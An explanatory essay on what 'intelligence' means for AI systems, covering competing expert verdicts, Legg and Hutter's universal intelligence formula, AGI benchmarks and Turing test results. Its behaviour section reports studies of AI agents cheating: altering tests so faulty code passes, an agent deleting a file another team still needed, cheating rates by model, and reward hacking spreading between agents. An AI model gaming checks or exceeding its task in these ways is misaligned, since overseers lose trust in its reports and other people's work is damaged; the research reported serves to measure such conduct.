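# The dimensions of intelligence and how they apply to artificial systems

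## What "intelligence" means, and four verdicts on language models

Intelligence is a broad name for the abilities that people and animals use to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Researchers have applied the word to machines since the 1950s without agreeing on what it means. The question became pressing with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because well-informed people came to opposite conclusions about whether they are intelligent. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) traces part of the disagreement to the word itself and compares four verdicts.

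In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research judged in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could be considered "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In October 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, said in an interview that they understand, are intelligent and have experiences in the sense that people do, as CBS News reported in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). In February 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said at a summit in Dubai that AI's cognitive abilities fell short of those of cats and dogs, according to Gulf Today's *AI will not replace humans any time soon Chief AI Scientist* (2024). In *Large Language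 Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) saw "little reason" to expect intelligence from language models, because training toward test scores had produced only capability, meaning things a system can do.

The four verdicts span two and a half years and concern somewhat different systems, which could explain some of the disagreement. It cannot explain all of it, because neither Hinton nor LeCun has changed his view. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) describes a 2025 lecture in which Hinton again argued that language models understand what they process. LeCun has since left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and in July 2026 he still regarded language models as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

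Nguyen argues that the four verdicts concern different facets of intelligence: performance for Bubeck and colleagues, behaviour for Hinton, reasoning for LeCun and efficiency for Krakauer and colleagues. He expects that debates would become more precise and conflicts easier to disentangle if everyday language had a separate term for each, an "intelligence-X" with X standing for the facet. He offers this briefly, as a hypothetical refinement, and does not expect it to end disagreement. In his view, determining whether a system really reasons or understands takes experiment and theory, not just clear terms.

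The labels are partly Nguyen's own inference. He notes in a footnote that Hinton does not seem to have defined intelligence or understanding anywhere, and he acknowledges that Krakauer and colleagues stress other things besides efficiency. LeCun's complaint is also about more than reasoning. In interview remarks quoted in *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he credits cats with memory, planning and a grasp of the physical world. Much like Nguyen, the post cautions that "smart" can refer to many abilities, and it gives the example that cats cannot summarise the news.

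### The systems under discussion

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the opening of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. To generate text, a program selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. After this first stage of training, the network continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers add a second stage called post-training. They train the network on examples of requests carried out properly and reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

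A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out many steps of working before it answers. They do this largely by rewarding correct solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. GPT-4 came before such models. The term "reasoning model" describes the training and the output, whether or not the model is reasoning in the sense that its written steps actually support its answer.

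An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and software that runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. Nguyen points out that a model that hands part of a job to a tool takes on the tool's reliability. An agent that sends its arithmetic to a calculator will get the arithmetic right, so anyone who calls it good at arithmetic has to decide whether they mean the model alone or the whole agent.

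Most claims about what these systems can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Nobody can test a system on everything it might meet in use, so a benchmark tests a sample. Its score is meaningful only if the system did not see the answers in training and has learned the skill the tasks were meant to test. Developers also use scores as targets and improve whatever raises them. Krakauer and colleagues are referring to this practice when they say that training has produced only capability.

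GPT-4 no longer represents the field well. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release in November. The models also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check line by line.

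### One equation, four facets

Suppose a student, a pocket calculator with an equation solver, and a language model all give the correct solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which are 2 and 3.

*Performance* is how well a system succeeds at tasks that can be scored, and over how wide a range. The calculator, the student and the language model do equally well on the equation. If the exam also included a word problem and an essay, the calculator would score nothing on those, while the student and the language model could still answer them.

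*Behaviour* is what a system does as seen from outside, regardless of whether anyone scores it or what produces it. The calculator displays two numbers. The student and the language model can show their working, rephrase a step for someone who is stuck, and respond to that person's objections. A reader with only the two transcripts might have trouble telling which came from the student.

*Reasoning* is reaching a conclusion or a plan through steps that support it, as opposed to recalling or guessing it. A student who looks for two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6 has reasoned, while one who remembers the solutions from last week's worksheet has not, though both may write the same answer. It is similarly unclear whether the language model reasoned, because its training text very probably contained this equation or many like it. The calculator is hard to classify for a different reason.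 It follows a sound procedure, but its designers found that procedure.

*Efficiency* is how much a system achieves relative to what it uses, and there are two kinds. *Learning efficiency* is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. The student may have needed a few dozen worked examples, on top of some years of school arithmetic. The language model needed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, though it learned a great deal besides algebra from it. The calculator never learned anything. *Resource efficiency* is how much a system achieves for the data, computation, energy or money it uses. The calculator is by far the most efficient of the three in this sense, since a small solar cell can run it.

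So the calculator comes last on behaviour and on learning, first on resources, and equal first on the one scored question. Anyone who wants a single ranking of the three must decide how much each facet counts, which the equation does not specify.

### Why no single definition has won

The founders of artificial intelligence did not define intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer on the subject. They conjectured that a machine could be made to simulate learning "or any other feature of intelligence" once someone had described the feature precisely enough, but they did not say what the features were. Their agenda already combined several facets of intelligence without separating them. They wanted machines to use language and to solve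 problems then reserved for people, and they guessed that a truly intelligent machine would improve itself. Another item on the agenda was efficiency. A machine can solve a well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in order, and they wanted a measure of computation that would rule out such methods.

Nguyen thinks the omission had lasting effects. Each research programme used one ability, such as problem-solving or language use, as a proxy for intelligence and judged progress by its own standard. When machines mastered a task that had seemed to require intelligence, the standard changed. He thinks the problem goes beyond vocabulary, because a field's concepts determine what its researchers try to explain and what they accept as evidence.

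Psychologists had been measuring intelligence in people for decades without agreeing on a definition. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts in 1986, they got two dozen definitions, as Gignac and Szodorai (2024) recount in *Defining intelligence*. The definitions did overlap, and 52 professors later signed a common statement covering abilities from reasoning and planning to learning quickly. Gignac and Szodorai object that the statement lists examples of intelligent abilities without saying what makes them examples of one thing.

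*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the largest such collection, with some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many are easy to sort by facet. Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" is about performance. David Fogel counts any system that generates adaptive behaviour in pursuit of goals, whatever its mechanism. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as abstract thinking, which belongs with reasoning. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" is about learning, and Ray Kurzweil's definition is about making the best use of limited resources, including time. The psychologist Hans Eysenck used separate labels, much as Nguyen would like. Intelligence A was the biology of the brain, Intelligence B its expression in everyday life, and Intelligence C the score on a test.

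Legg and Hutter argued that many of the definitions they had collected share a core idea, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately left out learning and understanding. An agent with those capacities will succeed in more environments, so a measure of success already reflects them. The definition is simple, but it treats every other facet of intelligence as a means to performance. Someone who thinks that how an agent reaches an answer matters in its own right has no reason to accept it.

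Later proposals have not resolved the disagreement. Gignac and Szodorai object that Legg and Hutter do not require the goals to be new to the system, and so cannot distinguish intelligence from expertise in practised tasks. They define intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal, and by that standard they found in 2024 that AI had shown achievement, perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence. By contrast, in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) considers a system intelligent with respect to a concept if, given examples of it, the system can generate further examples that a chosen set of judges cannot tell from the originals. A system that memorises can qualify, and so can one that has stopped learning, because Ng deliberately treats efficiency in learning as a separate dimension. These definitions are clear enough, but they use "intelligence"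 for different facets, and making any one of them more exact would not change that.

Nguyen doubts that more synthesis will produce a universal definition of intelligence and instead offers what he calls a characterisation. He describes intelligence as a many-sided property that arises from factors that each vary by degree, and he names six groups of these factors. He does not say how the six groups relate to his four facets. The closest fit is as follows.

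| Nguyen's factor | Nearest facet |
|---|---|
| Learning and problem-solving | Learning efficiency for the first, performance for the second |
| Adaptability and skill acquisition | Learning efficiency |
| Goal achievement, planning and prediction | Performance, except that planning belongs with reasoning |
| Knowledge and understanding | Performance, so far as a test can score knowledge; understanding has no settled place |
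| Reasoning and abstraction | Reasoning |
| Efficiency under resource constraints | Resource efficiency |

The fit is imperfect in places. A system can learn a great deal while learning very inefficiently, so the entries on learning also concern performance. Where understanding belongs depends on one's theory of it. Nguyen notes that behaviourists look for it in what a system can visibly do and functionalists in how its internal states are organised, while a third group requires a connection to perception and action. Gignac and Szodorai's complaint about the professors' statement also applies here, since the six groups of factors are again a list, though Nguyen does not claim otherwise.

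Behaviour, the facet he assigns to Hinton, has no row of its own. The six factors are things a system might have more or less of, and observers look for them in its behaviour. Someone who judges by behaviour may be judging any of the six, so Hinton's verdict is harder to match to one facet than the other three verdicts are.

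## Performance: success at tasks across a range

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most exact version of the view that intelligence is performance. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments and expresses that definition as a formula. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for any system, whether animal, person or program.

### A score over every environment

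Legg and Hutter use "agent" more broadly than the last section did, for anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

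In one of their examples, a machine tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

The formula adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

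- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
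- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Because simple environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

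The formula gives specialized systems low scores. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have scored almost perfectly in one environment of modest weight and very low in all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. They consider this ranking correct because the trivial program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed.

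A toy case with only three environments shows how the arithmetic works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

The specialist narrowly wins, despite failing completely in two of the three environments, because the one it has mastered is the simplest.

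### Simple in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard would make chess a very short program, and so a very simple environment. In the formal theory, the language is a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. The formula does not specify which reference machine to use.

Suppose a second language describes B in 2 bits and A in 3, and describes C as before. The specialist's total falls to 0.125. The generalist's stays at 0.244, almost twice as high, though neither agent has changed.

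Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem and gave two replies. One is that any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes each complexity by a limited number of bits and each weight by a limited factor. That is true, but in the toy case a factor of two was enough to reverse the ranking, and real translation programs can be much longer than one bit. Their better reply is that the choice of machine should matter little for agents that can handle a great many environments, provided the reference machine is itself simple. The generalist, for example, does equally well everywhere, so its score stays the same when the weights are swapped.

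Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much the measure depends on this proviso. Without it, one can choose a reference machine that puts most of the weight on a single environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy and gives no reward ever again after the first departure. That policy then scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if it is to do nothing. The paper also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Hutter had helped to devise both the measure and AIXI, and the paper calls the score "entirely subjective".

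Excluding such machines as contrived would require a test for naturalness. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test. Markus Müller tried ranking machines by how easily the others can imitate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests symmetry as a desirable property. A symmetric choice would, for example, give an agent that acts at random a score of one half on Leike and Hutter's scale from 0 to 1. Requiring symmetry would exclude some machines but would not single one out.

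Other critics object to favouring simplicity at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while almost all of an agent's score comes from those at or below 100. The "wide range" of environments is therefore, in effect, a range of rather simple ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does leave a gap in the argument, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and someone could accept it and still think that success in complex environments should count for more.

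The formula still has value because it makes explicit how much each task counts, which anyone who combines results into a single performance score must decide. But it isn't a usable test, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs to serve as environments and averaging an agent's results over them, and Legg and Veness developed a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). People who evaluate language models have mostly chosen the tasks themselves instead.

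### Choosing the tasks by hand

For their 2023 paper on "sparks" of AGI, Bubeck and colleagues tested GPT-4 largely on tasks they made up themselves, because the model might have seen the answers to standard benchmarks in training. They asked it to prove, in rhyming lines, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams. They also gave it problems from medicine, law and programming. They based their verdict on the "breadth and depth" of what it could do (quoted in Nguyen), and admitted that their method was informal and partly subjective. Another team could have chosen different tasks and been less impressed, and nobody could have said which set was the fairer sample.

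*Levels of AGI*, published the same year by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, attempted a more systematic approach. It keeps co-author Shane Legg's emphasis on results over inner workings, and rates a system separately for how well it performs and how general it is. The performance levels compare the system with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. By this scheme AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but only emerging. Because the two ratings are separate, the scheme does not have to trade depth against breadth as the toy example did. However, Morris and colleagues did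 not supply the set of tasks that would decide a system's level, so which tasks to sample remained an open question.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list of tasks for measuring progress towards AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The tasks cover ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistics on mental tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

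| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both systems are now old, so the totals are most useful as a record of the change between 2023 and 2025. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling a story some time after hearing it or spotting what is missing from a picture. Both models scored zero for memory storage because neither could retain new information between sessions.

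Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people, and their list of abilities leaves out physical skills. They say their score does not predict how much work a system could automate. Testers may use any suitable questions for each ability. This makes the test harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, but two testers may get somewhat different results.

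The equal weights have drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. It still earns 9 points for speed, yet he doubts that anything unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Such a profile can score well because the total is a plain average, which lets any strength make up for any weakness, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes in proposing an alternative. The opposite extreme is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 a zero because it lacks one ability. Which method is more accurate depends on whether the abilities can substitute for one another in practice, as they do when people compensate for a poor memory by taking notes.

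*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that psychologists had settled the scheme's ten abilities before anyone tested these systems, so a developer cannot pass by excelling at a favourable selection. Bubeck and colleagues' method lacked this strength. The paper adds that breadth here means covering many domains and does not require a system to carry its skills over to unfamiliar conditions.

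### Where the scores stand

Two of the hardest examinations of recent years are close to being too easy to measure further progress. Specialists in many subjects wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the leading models of the time failed most of them. In the January 2025 paper that introduced the exam, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 74.2%. The model had access to tools, so this is the score of an agent, not of the model alone.

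Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, already lists the original exam among the legacy tests in its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its index instead includes HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, according to the company's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When the collection appeared in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By September 2026 the best models had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

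These examinations measure the hardest things a system can do, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and when the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Some of the 18 models tested did far worse. Small error rates compound quickly, so a system that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The weakness is fairly specific, since nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images.

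An average score can hide where a system fails. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) describe two systems with the same mean score, one of which fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them. They propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely the successes are spread. A system whose successes lie close together on the easier side, followed by a clean decline, counts as more general than one with scattered successes. The spread has to be read together with the average, because a system that can do only the very easiest tasks also has little spread.

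### Practised tasks and novel ones

Gignac and Szodorai insist on novel goals because a high score can come from practice. They distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise, which can produce similar scores. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a particular area through instruction or practice, such as passing a bar exam. Expertise is exceptional performance after very extensive practice.

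Memory research illustrates how improvement on a single task can mislead as a measure of intelligence. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits. Two college students practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82, and one of them later reached 106. Such gains tend to be limited to the practised task. In another experiment, people who had trained on digits got no better at remembering letters. The two students' digit spans had grown at least tenfold or close to it, but nobody would conclude that they had become ten times as intelligent.

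Practice also distorts scores on reasoning tests. In Raven's matrices, people look for the rule behind a pattern of shapes. People who took a 36-question advanced version three times got about two more questions right on each repeat. Follow-up studies attributed the gains to familiarity with the format and better test-taking strategy, not to better reasoning. Publishers therefore restrict access to the questions. AI developers, by contrast, have often trained systems on the same kind of puzzle later used to test them, and test questions have also leaked into the training text unintentionally. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the scores of such systems measured achievement.

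The objection works well against a program trained on thousands of Raven-style puzzles. It is harder to apply to a language model whose training text includes most of what people have published, because it is unclear what "novel" could mean for such a model. Gignac and Szodorai's standard is that test takers should have had no exposure to the test and ideally should not know what type of question to expect. By that standard, almost no written test is novel for a language model, and few would be wholly novel for an educated adult. Their own example of objective scoring is a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which nobody could answer without having met that word or a related one before.

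Novelty is better treated as a matter of degree, by asking which shortcut a given test rules out. A system can't recall the answer to a question that has never been published, which is one reason FrontierMath uses new problems and keeps most of them private. The system may still adapt the solution of a similar problem. Rewording a familiar question, or changing one condition so that the well-known answer becomes wrong, catches systems that rely on surface similarity. A stricter test gives the system an unfamiliar game and leaves it to discover the rules, as some of the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed under learning efficiency do.

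If nobody has solved a problem, its solution cannot have been in a system's training text. AI systems have now solved a number of such problems, including the two in black hole physics that Anthropic reported. These were novel goals in the ordinary sense, so Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 conclusion no longer fits the best systems. Most human research reaches new results by familiar methods, so discounting the systems' solutions because their methods were familiar, as a defender of that conclusion might, would set a standard of intelligence that very few people meet.

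The distinction is still useful for interpreting an individual score. Two models may reach the same score on a medical exam after different amounts of practice, and the one that practised less is more likely to handle an unusual case well. A hospital cannot tell from the score alone which model that is.

### Whether the scores predict useful work

Psychologists value intelligence tests largely because the results predict other things. People with higher scores tend to do better at school, reach more demanding occupations and earn more. Gignac and Szodorai want similar evidence that AI benchmarks predict outcomes beyond the test itself, such as a system's effect on productivity. They concede that suitable outcomes to measure are hard to find when people use AI for so many purposes.

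The limited direct evidence gives little support for treating benchmark rankings as rankings of usefulness. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles with their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better with voters. Their puzzle scores also did not carry over to practical tests of answering science questions, extracting names and other details from text, and solving programming problems.

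This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The comparison covers only models available in 2025 and a handful of tests. Votes are an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar puzzles, and it may do that well yet be a poor guide to how well the system extracts names from documents.

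Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence, and they define generality as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is mathematically very close to Legg and Hutter's proposal. Both average success over many tasks, but Legg and Hutter weight the tasks by simplicity, while Dhar and colleagues leave evaluators to choose a distribution that represents actual use. That is more practical, but a hospital and a software company would choose different distributions and could reasonably rank the same two models in opposite orders.

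Some recent benchmarks choose their tasks by economic value. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built *GDPx* from fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and deliberately left out government, property and insurance. The best model scored 12%. The gap between this and 74% on Humanity's Last Exam is a reason not to treat exam results as a measure of how much professional work a system can take over. The low score also partly reflects the decision to make the test hard for the best models. To learn whether the higher-scoring of two models is more useful, someone would have to give both to people doing the same job and compare the results.

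## Behaviour: what a system does, whatever happens inside

Two programming agents can behave differently and still earn the same score. If one fixes the faulty code and the other alters the tests so that the faulty code passes, their scores will differ only if the scorer notices the alteration. Behaviour also includes manner, such as whether a chatbot says when it is unsure, and habit, meaning what a system usually does rather than the best it can do.

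### Tendencies and abilities

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls a system's tendencies "propensities" and proposes a way to measure them. Unlike an ability, a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A system that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to do the arithmetic.

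Their formula gives the probability that a system succeeds at a task:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

- θ is the strength of the propensity in the system.
- l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task.
- σ is the logistic function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- a determines how sharply success falls away near the limits.
- A scales the result so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the range.

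If there is no upper limit, the last factor equals 1 and the formula becomes a standard formula for ability, in which more is always better.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that ability would hardly matter, and induced opposite tendencies in six families of models. These included answering questions beyond the model's knowledge and preferring red to blue. A propensity estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and propensity and ability together predicted it better than either did alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies, the experiment is better evidence for the method than for large differences between ordinary models.

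Tests of cheating provide evidence about ordinary models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat in 25 everyday work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker and Faisal's article.

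| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

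In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. A model can also do better on one measure of good conduct than on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which were middling on cheating, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

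Conduct also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with some 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when there were no earlier submissions to see, 33% cheated. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. A company that runs its agents in teams could therefore see a very different cheating rate from the one in the table.

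### Turing's game and Ryle's chess player

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation. He dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who tries to work out which of them is the woman while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether a computer could play the man's part satisfactorily. In the later standard version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to identify the person.

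Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, emphasises that Turing's test replaced the question of whether machines can think and did not define thinking. Turing expected the use of the word to change, so that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He also predicted that by then the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast separate from the test, though many people have since treated it as the pass mark.

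Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". A student who has only memorised the material can answer prepared questions, but follow-up questions expose the lack of understanding.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had given a deeper reason for judging intelligence by action a year earlier, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that an intelligent act is a hidden piece of thinking followed by a movement. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, that consulting could itself be done intelligently or stupidly. Doing it intelligently would require consulting another rule, and so on for ever. Ryle concluded that to act intelligently is to act in a certain way, for instance by taking care, correcting mistakes and adjusting to circumstances.

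On this view, one good act is not enough to show intelligence. Ryle describes a drunk chess player who makes a brilliant move. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves are senseless and he would be unlikely to repeat it in the same position. So intelligence, for Ryle, is a disposition, which includes what someone would do in situations that never arise. A test can only sample a disposition, so a judge who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent in this sense must vary the questions a good deal.

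### Results of the Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the standard version of the test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a weak system. They analysed 1,023 games. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took each system for the human.

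| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. They did much better than that against ELIZA, but they picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human, over the real person, almost three times in four.

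The persona was a set of written instructions to answer as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, usually in fewer than five words, with no full stops and no great knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether the credit goes to the model or to whoever wrote the instructions, since developers could train a model to talk that way and the ease of redirecting it is part of what makes it capable. That is a good answer if the question is what GPT-4.5 can do, but a weaker one if the question is how it typically behaves, because without the persona most interrogators identified the human correctly.

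Few interrogators tested the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were right more often than most, so a machine had to seem ignorant to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

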